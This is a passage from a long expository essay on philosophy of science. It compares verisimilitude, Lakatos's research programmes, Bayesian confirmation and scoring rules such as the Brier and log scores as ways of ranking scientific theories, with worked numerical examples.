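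Tichý and Graham Oddie replied that Miller's translations are faulty. "Cold, rainy, windy" differs from the truth in one respect, while its supposed translation differs in three. If a possibility's identity depends partly on how near it lies to other possibilities, the two descriptions cannot express the same possibility. *Verisimilitude Vindicated*, a later defence of this position, calls Miller's argument a fallacy. But the reply has a serious drawback. Physicists can formulate classical mechanics in terms of mass and position or mass and momentum, and normally regard these as versions of one theory. Tichý and Oddie might have to say that they are different theories that we cannot compare.

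Niiniluoto was more willing to accept that closeness to the truth depends on a choice of vocabulary, and he argued that our interests in a particular inquiry can justify the choice. This seems the most reasonable answer to the example of Ann and Bob. Someone deciding what to wear needs the temperatures and should listen to Ann. An engineer working out how much a bridge will expand and contract each day needs the difference between them, which Bob got exactly right. But if rankings depend on our interests, we can't say without qualification that one false theory is closer to the truth than another.

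### How could anyone tell?

These measures compare a theory with the truth, which scientists usually do not know. Popper accepted that there is no criterion for recognising verisimilitude, just as there is none for recognising truth. Niiniluoto proposed that we estimate it by considering each possible truth and weighting it by its probability on the evidence. For the weather, the formula is

expected errors of A = sum over all cases of (errors of A in that case) × P(case | evidence)

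Suppose that a forecaster in a windowless room learns from a thermometer that it is hot. This refutes both "cold, rainy, windy" and "cold, dry, still". The forecaster gives the remaining possibilities these probabilities:

| Possible weather | Probability | Errors of "cold, rainy, windy" | Errors of "cold, dry, still" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Hot, rainy, still | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
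| Hot, dry, windy | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hot, dry, still | 0.1 | 3 | 1 |

The expected number of errors is 1.6 for "cold, rainy, windy" and 2.4 for "cold, dry, still". Both theories now have a probability of zero, but the forecaster still has reason to think that the first is closer to the truth. So an estimate of verisimilitude can distinguish between theories that have the same probability.

The method needs a list of all the possible truths and a probability for each, which is easy for three features of the weather and very hard for gravity. Popper distrusted such probabilities, so he could not easily use the method. We also cannot avoid estimates by adding known truths to our theories, because this can take us much further from the truth. Someone who believes that there are either 7 or 100 planets, and then learns correctly that there are more than 7, will conclude that there are 100.

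Popper treated corroboration as an indicator of verisimilitude. Lakatos objected that nothing in Popper's rules justified this, much as Salmon had objected about prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos asked Popper to accept a "whiff of 'inductivism'" by adopting a conjectural principle that connects corroboration to verisimilitude. The same entry points out that Lakatos needed such a principle as much as Popper did, since he also thought that science aims at truth but ranked theories only by their records.

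### Lakatos's rule for replacing theories

Under Lakatos's sophisticated falsificationism, scientists should reject a theory T only when somebody has proposed a rival, T′, that meets three conditions. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, states them roughly as follows:

1. T′ predicts novel facts, meaning facts that T makes improbable or forbids.
2. T′ explains everything that T got right, within the limits of observational error.
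3. Observation has corroborated some of the novel predictions.

Lakatos wrote that "there is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory." By "falsification" he meant rejection, since he thought accepted observations contradict practically every theory from the start.

He also judged series of theories, which he called research programmes, rather than single theories. The theories in a programme share a "hard core" of central claims that the scientists have decided not to give up. When predictions fail, the scientists instead change a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions around the core. The programme also includes a rough plan for developing better versions of the theory.

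Lakatos called a research programme theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some novel fact, and empirically progressive if observation corroborates some of these predictions. He called a programme progressive if it is both, and degenerating otherwise. In a degenerating programme, scientists change their assumptions only to accommodate facts that other people have already found, or their new predictions keep failing.

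### Bohr's atom

One of Lakatos's main examples, in his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave, is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom. Hot hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths, which fall into several series. Bohr supposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits and emits light only when it jumps from one to another. Johann Balmer and Friedrich Paschen had already described two of the series that this model predicted. The model also predicted others, which, on Lakatos's account, experimenters found in 1914, 1922 and 1924.

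The model also seemed to have a counterexample. In 1896 the astronomer Edward Pickering had found a series of lines in a star's light that did not fit Bohr's formula for hydrogen. Alfred Fowler later produced the same lines in a tube containing hydrogen and helium, and argued that helium could not be responsible. Bohr replied that the lines came from helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. He predicted that the lines would appear in a tube of helium and chlorine with no hydrogen in it, and an experiment showed that they did.

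Fowler then pointed out that the measured wavelengths differed slightly from Bohr's predictions. Bohr answered that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, when in fact the electron and the nucleus both circle their common centre of gravity. To correct for this, one replaces the electron's mass m in the calculation with

m / (1 + m/M)

where M is the mass of the nucleus. A helium nucleus is about four times as heavy as a hydrogen nucleus, so the correction is smaller for helium. For the same jump, the model with a fixed nucleus implied that hydrogen's wavelength is exactly 4 times helium's. The corrected model gives about 4.0016, and Fowler accepted it.

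In 1915 Arnold Sommerfeld extended Bohr's model with elliptical orbits and corrections from Einstein's theory of relativity. His version explained why some hydrogen lines are pairs of lines very close together. Albert Michelson had observed these pairs in 1891, and Bohr's first model could not explain them.

All of these models were false, and physicists replaced the whole programme with a new quantum theory from 1925 onwards. The models even relied on contradictory assumptions, since Bohr kept part of an electromagnetic theory that implies a circling electron should constantly lose energy. They are all equally falsified, but Sommerfeld's model ranks above Bohr's first one under Lakatos's conditions. Lakatos simplified the history, however. He wrote that Bohr had planned the later steps from the start, including the electron's spin, but conceded in a footnote that Bohr accepted spin only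 in 1926.

### What kind of ranking is this?

Lakatos's rule compares theories in pairs, and it often leaves a pair unranked. If each of two theories explains something that the other cannot, neither supersedes the other. Until someone measures where the ball is after 5 seconds, the rule does not rank Galileo's law against the rigged law either, because observation has not corroborated any prediction on which they differ. The rule also doesn't measure how much better one theory is than another. Lakatos spoke in his lectures of a continuous scale that starts at zero for pseudoscience, but he gave no method for calculating a theory's place on it.

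The ranking depends on what counts as a novel fact. At first Lakatos required that nobody had known the fact beforehand, so Einstein's theory earned no credit for explaining the shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known for decades. Lakatos later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's amendment, which also counts a known fact as novel if the programme's central claims were not devised to explain it. By this standard the Balmer series probably counts in Bohr's favour, since Lakatos reported that Bohr had not heard of Balmer's formula when he wrote the first version of his paper. The amendment gives sensible results in both cases, but it makes a theory's rank depend on what its inventor was trying to do, which can be hard to establish.

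The ranking can also change quickly. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, compared two research programmes that explained differences in IQ scores between groups, one by environment and the other by heredity. He argued that the environmental programme was degenerating compared with its rival. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence that scores had risen greatly from one generation to the next in many countries. Heredity could not explain these rises, and the environmental programme moved ahead. Lakatos's method allows for such reversals, but this one shows that a programme's rank at a given date may be a poor guide to its future.

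### When should scientists give up?

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend criticized Lakatos's model in *Consolations for the Specialist* and developed the criticism in *Against Method* (1975). He argued that if scientists must abandon a programme once it starts to degenerate, they will abandon some that would have recovered. But if they may continue for as long as they like, the method rules nothing out and is hard to distinguish from Feyerabend's own slogan, "anything goes".

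Research programmes sometimes recover. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout suggested that the atoms of all elements are made of hydrogen, so their weights should be whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Careful measurements gave chlorine a weight of about 35.5, and by the late nineteenth century most chemists considered the idea refuted. Physicists then discovered that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights of about 35 and 37, and revived a modified version of Prout's idea. A rule that gave programmes 50 years to recover would have ended this one too early, and any longer limit would be just as arbitrary.

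Lakatos answered that his method was for appraising programmes, not for advising scientists. He thought they could rationally continue with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its failures openly. Feyerabend compared this to a state whose police may call people criminals but may never arrest anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no developed reply in the letters Lakatos wrote to Feyerabend in his last years, and considers the problem still open.

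Feyerabend was right that Lakatos had no rule for when to abandon a research programme. But a ranking can be useful without one, just as a league table is useful even though it doesn't settle when a club should dismiss its manager. Someone deciding whether to fund a struggling programme also needs to know the probability that it will recover, what the work will cost, and how much a success would be worth. Lakatos's account of progress doesn't provide any of these.

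## Is falsification a special case of Bayesian confirmation?

Lakatos ranked research programmes without giving them probabilities, whereas Bayesians give theories probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. Some Bayesians think this also explains what was right in Popper's view, because falsification is the extreme case in which evidence lowers a theory's probability to zero or very nearly zero.

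The probability here is a person's degree of confidence in a theory, which philosophers call a credence. In *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Strevens (2012) contrasts credences with an older model in which a scientist accepts a theory, rejects it, or does neither. A credence can take any value from 0 to 1, so it can distinguish between theories that a two-valued verdict leaves tied.

### Successes, failures and odds

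The odds of theory A against theory B are the probability of A divided by the probability of B. If we write out Bayes's theorem for each theory and divide one by the other, the shared denominator cancels and leaves

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. The ornithologist who gave two theories about swans probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 had odds of 1 to 3. A white swan was 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as probable on the first theory as on the second, so the odds became 1.5 to 3, or 1 to 2.

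Now suppose that A gives some outcome a probability of 0.99 and B gives it 0.5. If the outcome occurs, the odds of A against B are multiplied by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If it doesn't, they are multiplied by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, that is, divided by 50. A therefore needs six successes to make up for one failure. The table shows how these factors change as A's prediction becomes more definite.

| Probability of the outcome on A | Success multiplies A's odds by | Failure divides A's odds by |
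|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1.998 | 500 |
| 1 | 2 | no finite number: A's probability is now 0 |

The last row is *modus tollens*. If A implies the outcome and the outcome doesn't occur, A's probability falls to zero, however high it was before, whereas a success only doubles the odds.

However, the asymmetry depends on the rival, and a success can count for more than a failure when the rival gives the predicted outcome a very low probability. If B had given the outcome a probability of 0.001, a success would have multiplied A's odds by 990, while a failure would have divided them by only about 100.

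The last row also assumes that the report of the failure is certain, and Popper denied that any report is. Suppose that A implies the outcome but observers wrongly report a failure one time in a hundred. The probability of a reported success given A is then 0.99, as in the second row. This fits Popper's view that basic statements are fallible better than the strict limiting case does, because once a theory's probability reaches zero it can never rise again, even if the report turns out to be mistaken.

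Bayes's theorem also captures Popper's complaint about theories that explain everything. If A and B start with equal probabilities, a success raises A's probability from 0.5 to 0.66 and a failure lowers it to 0.02. The average of the two, weighted by how probable each result was, is 0.5, the probability A started with. So if one result would raise a theory's probability, the opposite result must lower it. A follower of Freud therefore can't count both the child's drowning and the child's rescue as support.

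### Who says that Popper's view is a special case?

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called Popper's view that theories can be falsified but never confirmed "yet another special case of the Bayesian rules". He argues that theorists can make their own theory predict an outcome with certainty, but they cannot control how probable the outcome is on other theories, including ones that nobody has thought of. A success can therefore raise a theory's odds only by a limited factor, while a failure can lower them by any factor. For example, a result with a probability of 0.0001 per cent if the theory is true and 1 per cent if it is false divides the theory's odds by 10,000.

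The physicist Edwin Jaynes laid much of the groundwork for a Bayesian account of falsification by arguing from historical cases that an anomaly threatens a theory only if some alternative accounts for it better. Jaynes did not connect this with Popper, but Costa (2025) does in *Evidence and Elimination*, holding that scientists have falsified a theory when its posterior probability is negligible compared with that of a rival. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, says flatly that Popper was wrong and credits Bayesian theory with explaining why risky predictions matter. King's robot Adam, which studied yeast genes, put this into practice by choosing experiments that would discriminate between hypotheses and then revising their probabilities.

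Alan Forrester's blog post *Yudkowsky on Popper* gives a critical rationalist's reply. Popper thought that knowledge grows by guessing and criticism, and that experimental tests are only one kind of criticism. Forrester denies that the rules of probability can describe this process, and points to Popper's many arguments against inductive probability. He also disputes the history, arguing that conflict with special relativity did more to overthrow Newton's theory of gravity than any failed prediction did. Newton's theory implies that moving a mass changes its pull everywhere at once, which special relativity does not allow.

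Falsification by *modus tollens* is a special case of Bayesian confirmation, because anyone who uses probabilities must give zero probability to a theory that contradicts something certain. But Popper's philosophy also includes corroboration, which is not a probability, and rules about what scientists should do with a refuted theory. Neither follows from Bayes's theorem. One can also accept the arithmetic in the table while denying, as Popper did, that anybody can give a sensible probability to a universal law.

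### Bayes factors

Many theories leave some quantity open, so their likelihood depends on its value. One could use the value that fits the data best, but this would favour theories flexible enough to fit anything. Bayesians instead average the likelihood over all the values, weighting each value by how probable it was before the data:

P(E | M) = sum over all values v of P(E | v, M) × P(v | M)

(For a continuous quantity, the sum becomes an integral.) The Bayes factor of two models is the ratio of these averages.

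One model of the coin that landed heads 540 times in 1,000 tosses is that it is fair. Another is only that it has some constant probability of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally probable beforehand. The best-fitting value, 0.54, makes the result 24.6 times as probable as a fair coin does. But most values fit terribly, so the second model's average likelihood is only 1/1,001, slightly less than the fair coin's 0.00103. The Bayes factor for the second model over the first is about 0.97, which very slightly favours the fair coin.

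*It's all in your head* (2026) splits a Bayes factor into the likelihood ratio at the best value (here 24.6) and an "Occam factor", the penalty for averaging (here about 1/25). The name comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. In 1980 the statisticians Adrian Smith and David Spiegelhalter called the Bayes factor a "fully automatic" razor, because nobody has to add the penalty by hand.

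The automatic razor does not penalise the rigged law, which agrees with Galileo's at every time measured so far. With k fixed at 0.5, the rigged law has no free parameter to average over. If k varies, every value still fits the five measurements perfectly, so the Bayes factor is still 1. Only tomorrow's measurement can change it. If the rigged family spreads its probability evenly over 100 possible distances and the ball is found at 25, as Galileo's law predicts, the Bayes factor will be 100 in favour of Galileo's law. Until then, a Bayesian who prefers Galileo's law has to give it a higher prior.

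### Dividing the blame

Bayesians can also use priors to answer the Duhem problem. Let T be Newton's theory and A the assumption that no unknown body is disturbing a planet. If both are true, the planet follows its calculated path. Suppose it deviates from that path, and that the deviation has a probability of 0.1 under each of the other three combinations of T and A being true or false. The table uses invented priors and treats T and A as independent.

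| Planet | T before | A before | T after | A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Mercury | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

A failed prediction counts mainly against whichever assumption was less certain beforehand. An astronomer who thinks there is quite likely an undiscovered planet beyond Uranus will keep Newton's theory, but one who has watched others fail to find a planet near the sun will start to doubt the theory.

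The weak point is the figure of 0.1 for the probability of a deviation if Newton's theory is false. Nobody can work out that probability knowing only that some other theory is true. *Bayes in the sky* (2008), a review of Bayesian methods in cosmology, makes this point about Neptune. We need a specific rival theory before we can calculate the probability.

Costa therefore compares whole packages, each consisting of a theory and its auxiliary assumptions. For Uranus, following Jaynes, the packages are Newton's theory with no further planet and Newton's theory with one. A planet in a given place would cause a particular pattern of deviations, but its mass is unknown, so the size of the pattern is adjustable. The Bayes factor in favour of the planet is

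(1 + λ)^(−1/2) × exp[ ½ × λ/(1 + λ) × z² ]

Here z is the strength of the pattern in the data, measured in standard deviations of the noise, and λ increases with the number of informative observations and the range of sizes the astronomer allowed beforehand. The first factor is the penalty for having an adjustable size, and the second is the reward for fitting the pattern. If λ is 100, a z of 2 gives a Bayes factor of 0.72, so the penalty outweighs the reward. A z of 3 gives 8.6, and a z of 5 gives about 24,000.

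Costa reports Jaynes's conclusion that the factor for Uranus was enormous, but puts no observations into the formula. The formula also assumes that we already know where the planet would be. The astronomers had to work that out from the same deviations, which calls for a further penalty. Both packages include Newton's theory, so even a huge Bayes factor would not show that an unseen planet explained the deviations better than a different law of gravity. It would show that the deviations were not noise, but few astronomers believed they were.

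### How strong was the evidence from Mercury?

The Mercury calculation does compare Newton's theory with a rival, general relativity. The planet's closest point to the sun was shifting by about 43 arcseconds (each 1/3,600 of a degree) per century more than Newton's theory predicted. Costa takes the measurement error to be 0.5 arcseconds. General relativity predicts the 43 arcseconds with no adjustable parameters, so it gives the measured value a probability density of 0.798, the highest that an error of this size allows.

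The rival hypothesis combines Newton's theory with Vulcan, the supposed planet inside Mercury's orbit. Vulcan could have caused a shift of almost any size, and Costa gives the shift a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 20. The density at 43 is then about 0.002, which makes the Bayes factor about 400 in favour of Einstein.

Costa then adds the failed searches for Vulcan. He treats them as a second measurement of the shift that Vulcan causes, with a result of zero and an error of 5 arcseconds. This makes a large shift so improbable that the density at 43 falls to about 10⁻¹⁸. Costa gives a Bayes factor of about 6 × 10¹⁷, although his formula yields 7.5 × 10¹⁷. That slip is harmless, but the error of 5 matters a great deal, and Costa does not derive it from the records of any search. The astronomers were looking for a planet and did not measure a shift in arcseconds.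 The table shows the results for other values of the error.

| Assumed error of the searches, in arcseconds | Bayes factor for general relativity |
|---|---|
| Searches left out | 400 |
| 20 | 2,900 |
| 10 | 1.8 million |
| 5 | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ |

The largest figures also rely on the extreme tail of the normal curve, where the model is least trustworthy. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) reports that William Jefferys and James Berger calculated a much smaller figure in 1992, with the shift favouring Einstein over Newton by about 30 to 1. Costa writes that the odds are overwhelming for any priors that aren't absurd. This is true if the ratio is 10¹⁷ but not if it is 30, because someone who began at 100 to 1 in favour of Newton would still favour him by about 3 to 1. All these calculations favour Einstein, but the margins vary too widely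 for any one of them to be quoted as the strength of the evidence.

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a further puzzle about Mercury. Astronomers had known about the shift for more than half a century before 1915, and Einstein had it in mind throughout his work on the theory. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) cites a 1907 letter in which he hoped that his new theory of gravity would explain it. If astronomers were already certain of the shift, its probability was 1, and evidence with probability 1 cannot change the probability of anything else. Bayesians usually reply that the likelihoods are hypothetical, and that we should ask how probable the shift would be on each theory if we did not already know about it. This is a natural way to read the calculations above, but the prior then belongs to an imaginary astronomer, and somebody has to choose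 that astronomer's other beliefs.

### How much does evidence support a theory?

The odds formula compares two theories. Scientists may also want to know how much the evidence supports a single theory, and Bayesians have proposed many ways to measure this. Brössel, in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*, lists nine. Bayesians agree that evidence confirms a theory if it raises the theory's probability, but not on how to measure the increase. Three of the common measures are:

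- the difference, P(H | E) − P(H)
- the ratio, P(H | E) / P(H)
- the likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Many Bayesians use the logarithm of the last two, which doesn't affect the rankings. The table applies the measures to the report that a die has landed on an even number.

| Hypothesis | Probability before and after | Difference | Ratio | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 1/6, 1/3 | 1/6 | 2 | 2.5 |
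| Four or six | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 4 |
| Not a one | 5/6, 1 | 1/6 | 1.2 | infinite |

The difference measure ranks "four or six" first and ties the other two. The ratio measure ties "six" and "four or six" for first and ranks "not a one" last. The likelihood ratio ranks "not a one" first, because rolling an even number proves it.

These disagreements affect philosophical arguments. For example, a theory padded with an irrelevant claim still gains support from the original theory's successes, and many Bayesians answer that it gains less. It does gain less on the difference and likelihood-ratio measures, but on the ratio measure "six, and it is raining in Vienna" gets the same score as "six". Fitelson (1999), in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation*, showed that many well-known arguments depend on the choice of measure. Brössel found four prominent arguments that no single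 measure on the list makes valid.

Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, argues that only the logarithm of the likelihood ratio makes differences between scores meaningful, as differences in temperature are. It is also practical because the scores of independent pieces of evidence can be added. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5, each success adds about 3 decibels and each failure subtracts about 17, on a scale where adding 10 decibels multiplies the odds by 10. But someone who cares about how much a belief has changed may still reasonably prefer the difference between the posterior and prior probabilities.

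The choice of measure doesn't affect the comparison of two specific theories on the same data. After 540 heads, for example, the likelihood ratio of 0.55 to 0.5 is 20.1 under all of them. The measures conflict mainly when two hypotheses started with different probabilities and we ask whether the evidence supports one more than it supports the other.

### Does probability favour theories that say less?

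Popper's preference for theories with high content is also an objection to Bayesians, because such theories are less probable, and scientists who wanted probable theories would say as little as possible. For example, "all planets move in circles" implies "all planets move in ellipses", so no evidence can make the first claim more probable than the second.

Bayesians reply by distinguishing between raising a theory's probability and making it high, as Popper himself did with his die. Suppose the circle hypothesis starts at 0.01 and the ellipse hypothesis at 0.05, and both imply a report whose probability beforehand was 0.1. The report multiplies both probabilities by 10, to 0.1 and 0.5. It strongly confirms the circle hypothesis, even though that hypothesis is still probably false.

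The reply shows that evidence can confirm a bold theory, but it gives no reason to prefer one. The ellipse hypothesis is still more probable, and by the difference measure it has also gained more confirmation. A better comparison is between theories that exclude each other, such as "circles" and "ellipses that are not circles". Suppose the circle hypothesis gives a planet a 0.9 chance of being in a certain patch of sky tonight, while the other hypothesis spreads its probability over ten patches and gives that one 0.1. If the planet is there, the odds of the circle hypothesis rise by a factor of 9, so a few successes would make the bolder theory much more probable than its rival. If the planet is not there, the odds fall by a factor of 9.

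Popper argued that non-circular ellipses must start out more probable than circles because there are more of them. But he treated every possible orbit as equally probable, which the laws of probability do not require. Someone can give circles a prior of 0.3 and all other ellipses together a prior of 0.2 without contradiction. "All planets move in ellipses" then has a probability of 0.5, which is still higher than the probability of the circle hypothesis, as it must be.

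Part of the objection still holds. "Something or other will happen tonight" has a probability of 1, but astronomers don't want it as a theory. A Bayesian cannot explain this by posterior probabilities and has to add that scientists also value information. Strevens mentions philosophers such as Isaac Levi who supplement credences with rules for accepting theories, though most Bayesians think such rules are unnecessary.

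### What if a law starts at zero?

Popper's claim that universal laws have a probability of zero is a more serious problem for the Bayesian account. Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence, so if "all swans are white" starts at zero, its probability stays at zero however many white swans we observe.

If the probability of the law that all swans are white starts above zero, it can rise quickly. Suppose the law has a prior of 0.01, and the remaining 0.99 goes to the view that some fixed share of swans is white, with every share from 0 to 1 equally probable. The probability of seeing n white swans in a row is then 1 under the law and 1/(n + 1) under the rival view.

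| White swans seen, and no others | Probability that all swans are white |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 98 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 |

So the dispute is about whether anyone may start with a probability of 0.01. Popper got a probability of zero by assuming that, before any evidence, the colours of different swans are independent. He argued that assuming swans resemble each other means assuming a fact about the world, which logic cannot supply.

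The mathematicians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys defended non-zero priors in 1921. Infinitely many rival laws can have positive probabilities if these shrink fast enough, as in the series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which adds up to 1. They proposed putting simpler laws first, and measured simplicity by the number of adjustable quantities. Popper pointed out that y = ax, y = ax², y = ax³ and so on all have one such quantity, and Jeffreys had said that laws with the same number could have the same prior. But infinitely many equal priors must all be zero. This is a good objection to Jeffreys's rule, but not to non-zero priors, since one could also rank these laws by their exponents.

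Popper had another argument, which resembles the rigged-law example. If a law has a positive prior and keeps succeeding, the probability of its next success approaches 1. But after any number of successes, we can construct a second law that also fits all of them and predicts a failure next time. Popper thought the same reasoning would make that failure nearly certain too, which is absurd. He overlooked that each new failure date needs a different law. Since these laws exclude one another, their priors cannot add up to more than 1, so they must shrink towards zero as the failure date moves further away, and the probability of a failure next time shrinks with them.

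Popper was right that no rule of logic supplies the 0.01. Bayesians who treat priors as personal opinions accept this, and say that an opinion only needs to be consistent. But then the table convinces only people who already gave the law some chance. Other Bayesians don't need laws to have a probability above zero. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap accepted that laws have a probability of zero but let the probability that the next swan is white rise with experience, which is often all that a person making a prediction needs. Likelihood ratios can also still compare two laws that each have a prior of zero, since one may give the data a hundred times the probability that the other does.

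### The best of a bad list

A posterior probability compares a theory only with the other theories considered. Suppose a coin is fair, but we consider only two theories: that its probability of heads is 0.4, and that it is 0.6. The two are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the change in the odds depends only on the surplus of heads over tails. In 1,000 tosses, a surplus of 32 either way is ordinary. If the odds start even, 516 heads and 484 tails make them 1.5³², or more than 400,000 to 1, in favour of 0.6.

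In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2011) base their criticism on the general result behind such examples. As data accumulate, the posterior probability concentrates on the models closest to the true distribution, as measured by expected log-likelihood, on which the logarithmic score for forecasts also depends. If two models are equally close, the posterior can keep shifting between them indefinitely. The closest model may also be a poor guide to what the scientist wanted to know. According to Gelman and Shalizi, all the models under consideration in social science are known to be false.

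A Bayesian could answer that any theory worth considering belongs on the list. The statistician Mark Schervish takes this position and sees no role for testing a model without a rival. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can list every distribution that might be right. Adding "none of the above" doesn't solve the problem, because we don't know how probable the data would be if that option were true, and the figure we choose may change the result substantially.

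They recommend checking the fitted model directly, by simulating data sets from it and comparing them with the real one. Suppose a coin alternates perfectly between heads and tails for 1,000 tosses, and the theories being compared are that the probability of heads is 0.5 or 0.6 on every toss. The data favour 0.5 by about 700 million to 1. But in simulated tosses of a fair coin, the result changes from one toss to the next about 500 times, rarely fewer than 450 or more than 550. In the real data it changes 999 times. This check shows that the winning theory is badly wrong, even though no one has proposed a better one. A check on the number of heads alone would have missed the fault.

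In their research on American elections, Gelman and his colleagues started with a model in which richer people were more likely to vote Republican, by the same amount in every state. When they plotted the fitted model against survey responses, they saw that it did not match. They then let the effect of income vary between states, and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election they wanted to include ethnic groups, and the new model also failed. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

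Gelman and Shalizi point out that by about 1900 physicists could see from Mercury's orbit and several other difficulties that something in Newtonian physics would have to change, although they did not yet have relativity or quantum mechanics. This counts against Costa's claim that an anomaly matters only when another theory makes it more probable. Costa and Lakatos are more convincing about when to replace a theory. A failed check is a reason to look for a new theory, but astronomers still needed Newton's to calculate planetary positions until somebody found one.

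Gelman and Shalizi also distrust Bayes factors because these can depend heavily on assumptions that hardly affect anything else. In the coin example, the flexible model allowed every probability of heads from 0 to 1, and its Bayes factor against the fair coin was 0.97. If we allow only values from 0.5 to 0.6, the Bayes factor rises to about 9.7. Yet both versions give almost the same estimate of the probability of heads, about 0.54, give or take 0.016. When possible, Gelman and Shalizi would rather build a larger model that includes both rivals as special cases than choose between them.

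## How do scoring rules rank theories by their forecasts?

Bayes factors compare theories by the probabilities they gave to the data. Scoring rules do something similar without requiring anyone to assign probabilities to the theories themselves. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the actual outcome into a number, and a theory's grade is its average or total score over many forecasts.

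As the coin example showed, results may never contradict a theory that gives only probabilities, so scientists need another way to grade it. Briggs, in *The False Hope of Falsification*, thinks that most scientific predictions are probabilistic. Even "tomorrow's high will be 70 degrees" usually means only that the high will probably be about 70.

### The Brier score and the log score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where people had argued for decades about how to grade forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing systems tempted forecasters to predict something other than what they expected, because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the score he proposed is the squared error

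(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. (Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his own figures are twice as large.)

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score, or log score, in 1952. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The best score is again 0, but there is no worst score, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. If someone forecasts an 80 per cent chance of rain and it rains, the Brier score is 0.04 and the log score is −0.22. If it stays dry, the scores are 0.64 and −1.61.

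### Proper and improper scores

Suppose that a forecaster believes the probability of rain is q but announces p. The Brier score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when p = q, so she does best by announcing what she believes. Her expected log score, and its slope as p increases, are

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), with slope (q − p) / [p(1 − p)]

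The slope is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the expected score is highest at p = q. Statisticians call such a score proper.

Many reasonable-looking scores are improper. The linear score awards the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if she announces 70 per cent, but 0.70 if she announces 100 per cent. Jolliffe and Stephenson show in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that a forecaster always maximises her expected linear score by announcing 0 or 100 per cent, unless her belief is exactly 50 per cent.

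Propriety matters for ranking theories as well as for encouraging honest forecasts. If q is the real probability of rain, the same algebra shows that the theory that assigns rain a probability of q has the best expected score under a proper rule. Under the linear score, in a place where it rains on 70 per cent of days, a theory that assigns rain a probability of 1 every day would have a better expected score than one that assigns the true probability of 0.7.

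Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, found this effect in 16,015 records of forecast and observed air pressure from the Pacific Northwest. Each record had five computer forecasts, which tended to be too similar. The error of their average was typically about 1.55 times what their spread suggested. Gneiting and Raftery turned each set of five into a bell curve and used several scores to choose the curve's width. Four proper scores were best at widths between 1.62 and 2.41 times the original spread. The linear score and a close relative were best at 0.05 and 0.02 times the spread, which would have made forecasts that were already too confident almost certain.

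A proper score can also stop rewarding honest forecasts, depending on how people use it. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes football prediction tournaments run by the mathematics department at the University of York. If only the winner gets a prize, players just behind the leader do better to gamble on extreme forecasts near the end. MacKay, leading the first tournament with a few games left, made his forecasts more cautious to protect his lead. He then noticed that they were almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which the player in second place had been submitting all along.

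### Ten days of rain

Suppose it rained on seven days out of ten, and four theories gave a forecast for each day. Theory A gave a 100 per cent chance of rain on eight days and a 100 per cent chance of dry weather on the other two. It was wrong once, when it forecast rain on a dry day. Theory D forecast the same outcomes as A but gave each a 90 per cent chance.

| Theory | Forecast | Verdict | Mean Brier score (lower is better) | Total log score (higher is better) |
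|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Certain each day, right nine times | Falsified | 0.10 | minus infinity |
| B | 70% chance of rain every day | Not falsified | 0.21 | −6.11 |
| C | 50% chance of rain every day | Not falsified | 0.25 | −6.93 |
| D | Same outcomes as A, at 90% | Not falsified | 0.09 | −3.25 |

D's squared error is 0.01 on nine days and 0.81 on the tenth, so the mean is 0.09. Its total log score is 9 × ln 0.9 + ln 0.1.

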